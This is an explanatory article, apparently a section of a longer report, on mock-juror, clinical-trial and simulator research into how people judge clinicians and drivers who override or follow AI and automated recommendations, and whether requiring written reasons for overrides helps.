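### What happened when jurors knew them

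In the brain-bleed case, telling jurors the AI's error rates substantially reduced support for the plaintiff. When the AI had flagged the bleed, disclosing its false discovery rate cut the share of jurors siding with the plaintiff from 72.9% to 48.8%. That was not significantly different from the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI, so the penalty for contradicting the AI disappeared. When the AI had missed the bleed too, disclosing its false omission rate cut the plaintiff's support from 50% to 34%.

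The effects were much smaller for lung cancer, at 5.6 points for the false discovery rate and 7.1 points for the false omission rate. With only about 136 people in each group, chance could produce differences of that size. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers suggest that participants may have thought the two conditions and their outcomes differed in severity. On this evidence, a radiologist cannot count on error rates to help in every case.

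The researchers think that reminding jurors that AI can be wrong makes them more forgiving of a radiologist's mistakes. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein describes the trap of believing that AI "gets everything perfect". This explanation fits the false discovery rate well, because a juror who knows that half of the AI's flags are false can see why a radiologist might dismiss one.

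A reminder that AI is fallible is a less natural explanation for the effect of the false omission rate. An AI that is wrong in only 1% of the scans it clears sounds very reliable, so a juror might reasonably conclude that a bleed it also missed must have been hard to see. That conclusion doesn't depend on correcting any magical thinking about AI. Testing a higher false omission rate, say 20%, could distinguish the two explanations. A reminder of fallibility should then help the radiologist even more, whereas a miss by a poor AI would be little evidence that the bleed was hard to see. The experiment used only one value for each rate, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

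Testing a single false discovery rate also leaves open how a better AI would affect a radiologist's defence. If the rate were 5%, the plaintiff's lawyer, rather than the radiologist's, would probably want jurors to know it.

### Reading the scan before and after the AI

In March 2026 the group published a second experiment, in *Nature Health*, on whether the order of work affects blame. *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), an article in *The American Journal of Managed Care*, describes the case, which again involved a brain bleed. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wants to give t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots but can worsen a bleed, so the patient first has a CT scan. The AI flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no evidence of a bleed. The patient receives the drug and suffers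 irreversible brain damage.

The researchers told the 282 participants that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances. They then randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions. In the single-read version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing the AI had flagged it. In the double-read version, the radiologist read the scan first without the AI and again after seeing its flag, and found no bleed either time.

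Of the 142 people who judged the single read, 106 (74.6%) sided with the plaintiff, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who judged the double read. The difference is 21.8 percentage points (rough 95% confidence interval: 11 to 33). One sentence in the AJMC article reverses the result, but the article's counts agree with Penn State's account.

The single-read result is close to the 72.9% in the first experiment, and the double-read result is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI. Reading twice may therefore cancel the penalty for contradicting the AI, although the comparison is between different groups of people. The similar single-read figures make the penalty more believable, but both experiments come from the same research group and use the same bleed case. Nobody has shown that a double read would help in the cancer case.

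This difference could be larger among juries than among individuals. If 12 jurors were a random sample of people like these participants, the chance that at least seven of them would initially favour the plaintiff would be about 94% after a single read and 47% after a double read. Deliberation could then narrow or widen the gap.

The team did not study why the double read helped. In the double read, but not the single read, the radiologist looked at the scan twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result. Jurors may have given credit for the extra effort, the independent opinion or both. An experiment where the radiologist read the scan twice after the AI flagged it would help to separate these explanations. If that helped as much, radiologists could save time by taking a second look only at scans where they disagreed with the AI.

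If radiologists read scans before seeing the AI's result, they have to do so for every scan, because they don't yet know which ones the AI will flag. In the AJMC interview, Bernstein describes this as a trade-off between reading time and liability that each practice has to settle for itself. Double reading would lower *k*, the penalty for a harmful override in the earlier calculation, but it would take time even when the radiologist and the AI agreed.

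Double reading might not make radiologists more accurate. In the heart-sound study described earlier, physicians who formed a view before seeing the AI's answer did no better. If the same is true of radiologists, a double read could protect them in court without reducing the risk to patients. In the *Nature Health* case, the patient suffered the same brain damage however many times the radiologist had read the scan. Bernstein thinks some ways of combining radiologists and AI would probably improve diagnosis, but wants more research on which ones.

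### Whether the penalty leads to unnecessary tests

Baird believes that jurors' reactions give radiologists a strong incentive not to contradict an AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he says in Penn State's account. He expects this to cause patients anxiety and discomfort from follow-up tests and to raise healthcare costs for everyone. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about more *defensive medicine*, in which clinicians order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

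For example, suppose a radiologist reviews the 100 flags from the AI in the worked example and judges 40 of them to be false alarms. The radiologist is right about 39, but one is a real bleed. Overriding all 40 flags spares 39 patients a needless follow-up scan but misses the bleed. The missed bleed could lead to a lawsuit like the one in the experiments, whereas if the radiologist followed up all 40 flags, the 39 patients scanned needlessly would rarely sue.

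As with the thyroid biopsy, some of those 39 scans might be good medicine, because a missed bleed is far worse than a needless scan. The extra scans are defensive only if the radiologist would have skipped them when considering only the patient's interests.

Over 52% of surveyed members of the Society of Breast Imaging named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, according to *Radiologist burnout*. The same article notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, where a patient's lawyer could later look for them.

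Evidence from outside AI also suggests that clinicians see tests as legal protection. *Can shared decision-making reduce medical malpractice litigation?* (Durand, Moulton and colleagues, 2015) reviewed a study of maternity care in which staff gave pregnant women leaflets to help them make their own choices. The staff felt that ordering more tests and procedures protected them better from lawsuits than promoting the leaflets and the women's preferences did. The study recorded this belief but did not establish how many tests they ordered because of it.

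Hospital data provide less direct evidence. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists rejected fewer of an AI's positive findings over time. They list pressure from institutions to avoid missed diagnoses and liability as one possible cause, but they measured agreement with the AI and did not count extra tests.

Automation bias could produce the same behaviour without any fear of a lawsuit, since a radiologist who follows up a false flag may simply believe it. The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Bernstein's group in which incorrect AI results misled radiologists even in less ambiguous cases. None of these studies measured how many follow-up tests radiologists request because they are afraid to contradict an AI, so Baird and Bernstein's concern is plausible but unproven.

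### Correct overrides

As in the chemotherapy experiments, every override in these cases was a mistake, so the results do not show how people judge a correct one.

Pezzo and Pezzo asked about successful decisions in a smaller experiment with 59 undergraduates. When a doctor made a correct diagnosis, the students rated the decision less favourably if the doctor had used a computer aid. The students may have given the aid some of the credit. If so, a doctor who was right because they rejected the aid's advice might get more credit, since none would go to the aid.

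A doctor sued over a wrong override could also cite their correct ones. The radiologist in the invented example could point out that 39 of their 40 overrides were right. Jurors might find this more persuasive than the AI's false discovery rate, because it concerns the radiologist's own judgment. Neither experiment gave participants a record of past overrides.

The experiments also left out patients harmed by a false flag. A radiologist who accepted one could expose a patient to a risky, unnecessary procedure, and jurors might punish that too. Without this comparison, the results show part of the legal risk of overriding a flag but little about the legal risk of accepting one.

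### Radiologists who record a reason

In both experiments, participants learned that the radiologist had found no abnormality, but not why the radiologist thought the AI was wrong. For example, a radiologist might write that the bright spot on the scan looked like a harmless calcium deposit. No experiment appears to vary whether a clinician recorded such a reason for overriding an AI. The closest evidence concerns doctors who recorded a discussion with a patient.

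Durand and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Barry and colleagues in which 47 mock jurors considered a doctor sued for not giving a patient a PSA test, a blood test that screens for prostate cancer. The doctor had met the standard of care according to 72% of jurors if the patient's notes documented that doctor and patient had made the decision together, and according to 94% if the patient had used a video explaining the options. Durand and colleagues scored the study's quality at 10 out of 26 and warn of a high risk of bias.

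A later set of mock trials, reported in *A Decision Aid May Offer Liability Protection for a Bad Obstetrical Outcome* (2018), also found that a decision aid for patients protected the doctor. The patient was choosing between a repeat caesarean and an attempt at vaginal birth.

The defence fared worse in a real lawsuit over PSA testing. In 1999, Dr Merenstein discussed the test's advantages and disadvantages with a 53-year-old patient, in line with national guidelines. Durand and colleagues report that the court still held his residency programme liable for failing to meet the standard of care. A sound reason for departing from what other doctors do may not convince a jury after a patient has come to harm.

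The timing of a note may also matter. In the case report *Beware of Reversal of an Anticoagulated Patient with Factor IX*, Moore, a doctor and lawyer, advises physicians who depart from hospital guidelines to document their reasoning clearly. In that case, the senior doctor wrote the chart three days later and the intern seven days later. Moore warns that after a bad outcome, jurors can suspect that a late note was written to protect its author. This is professional advice rather than experimental evidence, but it suggests that a radiologist should record a reason before learning whether the AI was right.

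These findings may not transfer to radiology. The patients in the PSA and childbirth cases took part in the decision, so jurors could attribute the outcome partly to the patient's choice. A radiologist checking a scan for a bleed usually doesn't discuss the decision with the patient, and the reason for rejecting an AI flag has to come from the image.

A recorded reason could even make the radiologist's position worse. If the supposed calcium deposit turned out to be blood, the note would show that the radiologist had seen it and misread it. Some jurors might respect the careful thought, but others might find a misreading harder to forgive than an oversight.

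## What happens when clinicians must write down a reason

Having to explain an override in writing may change what a clinician decides, and the note may later help or hurt the clinician in court. Since at least the early 2000s, hospitals have asked doctors for reasons when they dismiss computer warnings. Researchers have tested these requirements in trials and read the reasons doctors enter. Psychologists had already studied how people behave when they expect to have to explain themselves.

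### When expecting questions improves thinking

In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability and found that its effects vary widely. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability makes people more self-critical only under fairly narrow conditions. Before they decide, they have to expect questions from an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and they must not feel pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

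Suppose the endocrinologist in the thyroid case knows before the appointment that a respected colleague will ask how they read the scan, but doesn't know what the colleague will think. They can't tailor their answer to the colleague's view, so the best way to prepare is to look for weaknesses in their own reading. If they know that the head of department expects a biopsy for every flagged nodule, the easiest way to prepare is to order one. If they have already told the patient that the lump is harmless, later questions are more likely to make them defend that opinion than reconsider it.

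Lerner and Tetlock found that people who know their audience's views tend to shift towards them. *Do the Right Thing* similarly reports that, in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, accountability sometimes led staff from several advertising agencies to stress what the people they answered to would accept over what was most accurate. A clinician who expects questions from a hospital that has bought an AI tool can probably guess which answer the hospital would more easily accept.

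Accountability can also make people check a machine more carefully. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. They missed fewer problems that the aid had not reported and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

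These students had to answer for everything they did, including following the aid. The experiment therefore gives little support to a hospital rule that asks doctors for reasons only when they override a recommendation, because that rule doesn't make them answer for following a wrong one.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put them through simulated flights. Telling pilots they were accountable did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This may be because careful pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Even if feeling accountable does reduce errors, a compulsory form may not make clinicians feel that way.

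### Answering for the process or the outcome

People can be held accountable for how they reached a decision (*process accountability*) or for how it turned out (*outcome accountability*). Requiring doctors to type a reason while prescribing is a form of process accountability. Negligence law also formally judges the doctor's conduct, but a lawsuit starts after harm, and the missed-bleed cases suggest that jurors find it hard to ignore the outcome.

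In the chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock say that experimental psychologists have mostly favoured process accountability, and they criticise gaps in that research. Shefali Patil, the first author, later described the burden AI places on doctors.

The advantage of process accountability may depend on the task. In three experiments, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that it consistently produced better judgments than outcome accountability when the task was fairly simple. The advantage did not carry over to "configural" tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Process accountability helped people analyse clues one at a time, which is less useful when the clues interact. Many clinical disagreements involve interacting clues. Dr Parker's patient, for example, had an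 old bleed, kidney disease and a small clot, and the right treatment depended on the combination.

Holding people accountable for outcomes also has a benefit, because it rewards them for being right. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* compared forecasters who were accountable for their process, their outcomes or both. Those accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for process, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for outcomes. A doctor who types reasons for overrides but never learns how the patients fared is accountable only for process, and may get better at writing reasons without getting better at choosing when to override.

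Medicine has had several controlled field trials of accountability. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), a US book on improving the work of intelligence agencies, calls accountability "no panacea" and argues that any new form of it needs such trials.

### How an accountable justification works

An *accountable justification* is a prompt that asks a clinician to write a reason for departing from guidance and places that reason in the patient's record. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment of acute respiratory infections* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes one designed to reduce unnecessary antibiotics. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and bronchitis, even though viruses cause most cases and antibiotics do not work against viruses.

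1. The clinician enters a diagnosis such as acute bronchitis and orders an antibiotic.
2. An alert appears with a short summary of the guideline, which advises against antibiotics for that diagnosis.
3. A clinician who still wants to prescribe ticks a box and types a reason. The software offers no ready-made reasons to choose from.
4. The software copies the reason into the patient's record, where other clinicians can read it. The alert includes a warning that this will happen.
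5. If the clinician types nothing, the record instead contains the line "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".
6. If the clinician cancels the antibiotic, the record contains neither a reason nor that line.

The alert does not appear for patients with certain other illnesses, because the guideline is less likely to suit them.

The clinician can still prescribe, but Persell and colleagues expected several pressures to discourage it. The guideline summary signals what a good doctor should do. Colleagues can read the entry in the record and judge the decision. Cancelling the order is also easier, because it requires no typing and people tend to regret a harmful action more than a harmful failure to act.

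In the earlier calculation, typing the reason adds to *d*, the burden of explaining an override, and the permanent entry may add to *k*, the penalty if the override ends in harm. Without the default line, a clinician could leave the box empty and the record would look the same as if nobody had asked for a reason.

The design fits Tetlock's conditions poorly. The clinician knows what the audience thinks, because the alert has just summarised it, and the alert appears after the clinician has chosen the antibiotic. People tend to conform or defend themselves in those circumstances. The clinicians in the trials did know about the prompt beforehand, so some may have thought harder before ordering. But Persell and colleagues largely wanted conformity, because they believed that many doctors already knew the guideline and prescribed antibiotics anyway.

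### Two antibiotic trials and an opioid trial

*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of the prompt in a single Chicago practice. Meeker and colleagues (2016) ran a larger trial in practices in Massachusetts and California. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) includes that trial's results in a review of 17 studies. In *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing*, Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022) adapted the prompt for opioid painkillers. Their patients had headaches or new muscle and joint pain, which should rarely require opioids.

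All three trials also tested emails that compared clinicians' prescribing with that of their peers.

| | Antibiotic pilot | Larger antibiotic trial | Opioid trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians** | 28 in one practice | 248 in 49 practices | 525 in 48 practices |
| **Unit of random assignment** | Individual clinician | Whole practice | Whole practice |
| **Default line if the clinician gave no reason** | Yes | Yes | No |
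| **Effect of requiring a reason (95% confidence interval)** | Odds ratio 0.98 (0.42 to 2.29) | Fall 7.0 percentage points greater than in controls (2.9 to 9.1) | Odds ratio 0.74 (0.46 to 1.18) |
| **Effect of peer-comparison emails (95% confidence interval)** | Odds ratio 0.45 (0.18 to 1.11) | Fall 5.2 points greater than in controls (1.6 to 6.9) | Odds ratio 0.60 (0.38 to 0.96) |

An odds ratio below 1 means clinicians prescribed the drug less often, and an interval that includes 1 means chance could explain the difference. Requiring a reason therefore had a statistically significant effect only in the larger antibiotic trial.

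The pilot could hardly have detected an effect of the prompt. The researchers tested every combination of the prompt, the emails and a list of alternative treatments, which left three or four clinicians in each of eight groups. Antibiotic prescribing for infections that did not call for it fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% overall. It also fell from 12.3% to 3.4% among the four clinicians who had none of the three interventions, so there was very little unnecessary prescribing left for a prompt to prevent.

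Persell and colleagues suspect a Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is studying them. If they are right, the general sense of accountability that came from being watched may have outweighed the effect of a single prompt in the pilot. Clinicians who shared a practice could also have influenced one another.

The larger trial randomized whole practices, so colleagues in the same building had the same interventions. Its result is the best evidence that having to write a reason can change what doctors do. The trial's peer-comparison emails reduced prescribing almost as much without asking doctors to explain decisions about individual patients, so concern for their standing among colleagues could also reduce prescribing.

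In the opioid trial, practices in the control group prescribed opioids to 4.2% of patients, compared with 3.6% where clinicians had to give a reason, 2.6% where they received the emails, and 1.9% where they did both. After adjustment for differences between practices, the emails had a significant effect but the written reasons did not. The interval for written reasons includes both a halving of the odds of prescribing and a modest increase.

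Several things may explain the weaker result. The committees that oversee record software asked Kraemer and colleagues to leave out the default line, so nothing was added to the record when a clinician skipped the box. Clinicians in the control practices already saw an alert with prescribing advice. Opioid prescribing had also fallen sharply before the trial. Kraemer and colleagues had expected about 20% of patients to receive an opioid, but only 3.1% did.

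Clinicians went ahead with the opioid in 394 of the 447 cases (88%) in which they saw the alert. That figure combines all four groups, including the two in which nobody had to give a reason, so it doesn't show how often a request for reasons changed someone's mind. Kraemer and colleagues suspect that most clinicians had already decided by the time they entered the order. They also point out that the figure excludes anyone who expected the alert and never ordered the drug. Clinicians prescribed opioids to 703 patients, many more than the 447 alerts, so a large share of the prescriptions apparently had no counted alert.

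Anticipating an intervention may have affected prescribing more than the prompt did. Practices assigned to the peer-comparison emails already had lower odds of prescribing before the first email went out, though chance could explain the difference. Kraemer and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have changed their habits because they knew the emails were coming.

In another trial that Wang and Groene describe, Patel and colleagues (2018) sent primary care doctors a list of patients who were eligible for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and required a decision and a justification. Prescribing rose 4.1 percentage points more than under usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. When the doctors also saw how they compared with their peers, prescribing rose 5.8 points more than under usual care, which was statistically significant. With only 32 doctors in each group, the gap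 between the two results is too small to show that the peer comparison increased prescribing further.

### Rules based on guidelines and recommendations from AI

All of these prompts came from fixed rules that programmers had written from clinical guidelines, not from an AI. One such rule displays an alert when a doctor orders an antibiotic for bronchitis. The use of fixed rules affects what the trials can show about overriding an AI.

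A doctor can read a guideline, see why it advises against antibiotics and explain why this patient is an exception, but an AI's recommendation may come without reasons the doctor can address. Guidelines also help define the standard of care, so ignoring one is similar to rejecting standard advice in the chemotherapy experiments, which was the override mock jurors judged most harshly.

The trials also measured success by how often clinicians followed the rule. After excluding patients with a good reason for antibiotics, the researchers classed every remaining antibiotic prescription as inappropriate, so any fall in prescribing counted as an improvement. That is reasonable for the common cold. But if an AI is wrong in one case out of ten, some of the overrides that doctors no longer made would have been correct.

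### What clinicians enter

In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022), Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues examined drug warnings at two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, between June 2015 and December 2017. Doctors overrode 4.2 million of 4.4 million warnings, or about 4,500 a day. The software required them to pick a reason from a menu and then offered a box for free text.

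Doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of the overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43.4%. The second option records that a doctor made the decision but not why. About four in five overrides therefore have no recorded clinical reason. Doctors typed their own entry in under 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Most of the warnings did not merit a written reason from the doctor. Nearly 80% were about duplicate drugs, and these warnings could appear when a doctor ordered tablets of different strengths to make up one dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. On hospital wards, doctors saw more than three warnings for every drug they ordered.

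An override with meaningless text was not necessarily a bad decision. Two pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides against the patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate. The 79% figure does not apply to all 4.2 million overrides, because the researchers sampled similar numbers of most kinds of warning, and duplicates made up only 37 of the 307. The pharmacists approved 86% of the overrides of duplicate warnings but only 43% of the overrides of new drug allergy warnings, where a mistake can be fatal. Doctors who see the form mostly for unimportant warnings can get into the habit of clicking past the few that matter.

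*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied a system with far fewer trivial warnings, at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The system warned of drug combinations likely to cause serious injury, and doctors accepted 40% of the warnings. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 158 of the 496 (32%) inappropriate.

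That share is higher than the 21% in Riyadh, but the Boston clinicians were not necessarily more careless. Slight and colleagues deliberately picked the clinicians who overrode the most. They also classed certain dangerous combinations as inappropriate without considering whether individual patients were exceptions. A hospital that removes trivial warnings also removes many easy, correct overrides, so mistakes can make up a larger share of the overrides that remain.

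The Boston clinicians at least chose meaningful reasons, most often "will monitor as recommended". Slight and colleagues examined 121 otherwise appropriate overrides with that reason and found that clinicians had done the monitoring in 43, or 36%. Apparently nobody else checked whether clinicians followed through. A colleague or a lawyer reading the record could wrongly conclude that someone was watching the patient's blood tests.

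A missing explanation could also be misleading, because the clinician may have had a sound reason and seen no point in typing it again. In 80 cases clinicians chose "other" and explained nothing, but in 70 of them the researchers found a possible reason elsewhere in the patient's notes. Often the patient had taken the two drugs together before.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug warnings. Doctors most often explained an override by saying that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Depending on the study, doctors overrode 46% to 96% of warnings, and reviewers judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. For warnings about drug combinations alone, the appropriate share ranged from zero to 95%. Because the studies covered different warnings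 and used their own criteria, a hospital can't conclude from a high override rate that its doctors are ignoring good advice.

### A compulsory reason for a blood pressure alert

More recently, *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed an alert that recommended drugs and tests to primary care doctors for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. This alert also followed fixed rules. Doctors could not close it without accepting the recommendation, giving a reason for overriding it or choosing "remind me next visit".

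Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (60%). In 650 of those cases, they chose to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. These were mostly reasons to wait, because the alert appeared when a doctor opened the chart, often before speaking to the patient. One doctor wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Tetlock recommends that people know, before they decide, that they will be questioned, but these doctors often had to give a reason before they had a treatment decision to explain.

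Some of the 98 typed comments were very useful. One, "Angioedema to ACE!", meant that the patient had once had a dangerous swelling reaction to the recommended type of drug. Another, "Does not have CKD", disputed that the patient had kidney disease, which could help the hospital correct the record or the rule. But one doctor typed only "x", and another demanded, in capital letters, that the hospital remove the alert.

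Doctors postponed another 182 alerts. Postponing required no reason, and Samal and colleagues suggest that some doctors may have used it to avoid giving one, though others may just have been busy. In 18 cases, the doctor postponed the alert again at a later visit. Requiring a reason only for overrides can therefore push people towards options that don't require one.

Accepting the recommendation required no reason either. The alert came with orders already ticked, and in four cases a doctor seems to have signed a drug order by mistake. One patient found losartan, a blood pressure drug, on their medication list and wrote that they had never taken it. The doctor replied that there may have been a misunderstanding. Four cases are too few to show how common the problem is, but requiring a reason for overrides would not have caught them, because the doctors had accepted the recommendation.

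The alert did more good than the override rate suggests. In the trial, 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alerts received care in line with the recommendation, compared with 34.6% of those whose doctors did not, and blood pressure fell further in the alert group. Some doctors seem to have dismissed the alert and taken its advice later, so counting overrides can exaggerate how much doctors disagree with the recommendation.

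### Whether overrides deserve the scrutiny

A hospital has a better case for demanding reasons if people are usually wrong when they override. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured this directly, though not with clinicians. They recruited 240 adults online in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, excluding professional dealers. Each participant judged whether the prices in 16 car advertisements were reasonable, with advice from an AI. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the advertisements so that the AI was right 75% of the time.

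| Share of all decisions | AI was right | AI was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participant followed the AI** | 54.2% | 15.3% | 69.5% |
| **Participant overrode the AI** | 20.8% | 9.7% | 30.5% |
| **Total** | 75.0% | 25.0% | 100% |

Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They made the right decision 63.9% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI. They had some ability to spot errors, since they rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, but they overrode the AI far too often.

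If having to write down a reason had deterred half of these overrides at random, participants would have avoided 10.4 percentage points of mistakes and lost 4.85 points of good corrections. Their accuracy would have risen to about 69% without anyone thinking harder. If it had instead stopped all the mistaken overrides and no others, accuracy would have reached about 85%, ten points above the AI alone. A hospital that measures only whether accuracy rose could therefore mistake a drop in overrides for better judgment.

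Even a perfect rule requiring reasons for overrides would not prevent the mistakes participants made by following wrong advice, which occurred in 15.3% of decisions and made up about two-fifths of all their mistakes. Requiring reasons for agreement as well might prevent some of these, but participants would have to explain more than twice as many decisions.

The experiment also tested the effect of showing participants a short written rationale for the AI's advice. With the rationale, they followed correct advice 75% of the time, compared with 70% without it, but they did not get better at rejecting wrong advice. An AI that gives a fluent reason for its advice, while users must write their own reason to override it, may therefore discourage both good and bad overrides.

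These figures do not apply directly to hospitals. Most doctors know much more about medicine than the participants knew about car prices, and the researchers excluded people with comparable expertise. The participants faced no patient, employer or court, and earned the same amount however well they did. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time, the same reluctance to follow it could have helped them.

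People may also differ greatly in how well they override an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions in the United States, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. If clinicians vary as much, a hospital that makes everyone explain every override will slow down its best doctors along with its worst. The hospital would need each clinician's results to know whose overrides to question.

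### When a written reason is worth requiring

The case for requiring a written reason is strongest when the advice is almost always right and clinicians depart from it out of habit or to please a patient. Antibiotics for colds are a good example. Few doctors have a good reason to prescribe them, those who do can state it in a line, and the exclusions spare doctors an alert in many of the cases where an antibiotic is justified. The larger antibiotic trial showed a benefit under these conditions, and it hardly matters whether doctors reflected more carefully or wanted to avoid writing a reason.

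Requiring a reason can do more harm than good when the AI's advice is less reliable. Suppose clinicians at a hospital want to override an AI 100 times and are right in 60 of those cases. If a compulsory note deters half of the overrides regardless of merit, 20 patients are better off and 30 are worse off. The hospital would see overrides fall by half, a result that an antibiotic trial would record as a success. To learn how the requirement affected patients, the hospital would need to know what the clinicians would have done without it.

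Hospitals could learn this by having clinicians record a view and a brief reason before they see the AI's answer. This would also be closer to Tetlock's conditions, because clinicians would not yet know which answer they would later have to defend. If a clinician then switched to the AI's recommendation, the hospital could check how the patient fared. In the heart-sound study, however, forming a view first did not make physicians more accurate, so the main benefit might be a better record of who changed their mind. Clinicians would also have to write something for every patient, including the many cases in which the AI agreed.

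A requirement to give a reason is likely to become a formality when it applies thousands of times a day, accepts answers with no content and sends them to nobody in particular. The Riyadh hospitals had all three problems. Better wording on the menu would not have solved them, because clinicians in Boston, who had a more specific menu, mainly promised monitoring that they did not carry out.

A hospital could require written reasons only for the most dangerous disagreements with the AI, and read more of the reasons it collects. It could also check whether promised follow-up, such as a blood test, took place, and tell the clinician how the patient did. Reviewers could judge other overrides from the ordinary clinical notes, as reviewers in Riyadh and Boston did for hundreds of overrides, often without a useful written reason. They could also use the notes to check a sample of cases in which clinicians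 followed the AI, which would bring some scrutiny to those decisions without adding forms.

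## Drivers who override or fail to override an automated car

In *shared control*, a person and an automated system divide the work of driving. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) note in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* that most driving automation on sale is at Level 2 of the car industry's scale. At that level, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time and remains responsible. Tesla's Autopilot works this way. In other designs, the person drives and the car takes over in an emergency.

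A driver supervising an automated car can make two opposite mistakes. A *wrong intervention* is an override that replaces a correct machine action with a harmful one, such as grabbing the wheel of a car that is safely in its lane and swerving into a pedestrian. A *missed intervention* is a failure to override a harmful machine error, such as letting the car hit a pedestrian it has not detected. In the thyroid case, dismissing a correct cancer warning would be a wrong intervention, and ordering a biopsy because of a false warning would be a missed intervention.

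Overriding a car takes much less effort than overriding a medical AI. George and colleagues had 24 people supervise a self-steering car in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. In one of two versions, the car gave up the steering as soon as the driver turned the wheel with slight force (0.2 newton metres), and began to take it back after the driver had eased off for more than a second. In every automated drive, the researchers made the car head for a motorcycle without warning, and only the driver could prevent the crash.

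### Blame when one driver errs and when both do

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues studied whom people blame when a shared-control car kills a pedestrian. They presented hypothetical crashes to almost 5,000 people, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*.

Their first study had 786 US participants. Each read about a car with a primary driver and a secondary driver, who monitored the primary driver and could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine, which made four types of car. Each participant judged both a wrong and a missed intervention. In the wrong intervention, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into a pedestrian. In the missed intervention, the primary driver stayed on a course that would kill the pedestrian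 and the secondary driver did not swerve away. Participants rated on 100-point scales how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The researchers analysed the two ratings together as a measure of blame.

When a person wrongly overrides a car, or a car wrongly overrides a person, only the driver who intervened has made a mistake. Participants gave that driver about 64 points more blame than the other, and it made no reliable difference whether that driver was the person or the car.

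In a missed intervention, both drivers make a mistake. Participants gave a human about 17 points more blame than a machine in these cases, mainly, it seems, because they were lenient towards the machine. When machines filled both roles, participants gave them 68 points on average. A machine that made the same mistake got 57 points if it was driving under a human's supervision, and 53 if it was supervising a human.

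Awad and colleagues then repeated the experiment with different materials and participants.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the driver who erred in a wrong intervention | Extra blame for the human in a missed intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories about four types of two-driver car | 64.3 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short stories about cars shared by a human and a machine | 57.6 | 17.5 |
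| 3 | 389 | Dilemmas in which either one or five pedestrians die | 11.9 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | Not tested | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic newspaper articles | Not tested | 2.6 |

In all five studies, participants blamed the human more than the machine for a missed intervention, but the size of the gap varied widely. The third study is a special case because it is debatable whether a driver who refuses to kill one person to save five has made a mistake. The fall from 10.7 points to 2.6 between the last two studies is more troubling, since the main change was from online volunteers to a representative sample. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may let carmakers off too lightly, but the 2.6-point gap, their best estimate of what the general public thinks, supports that warning much less than the 17-point gap in the first study.

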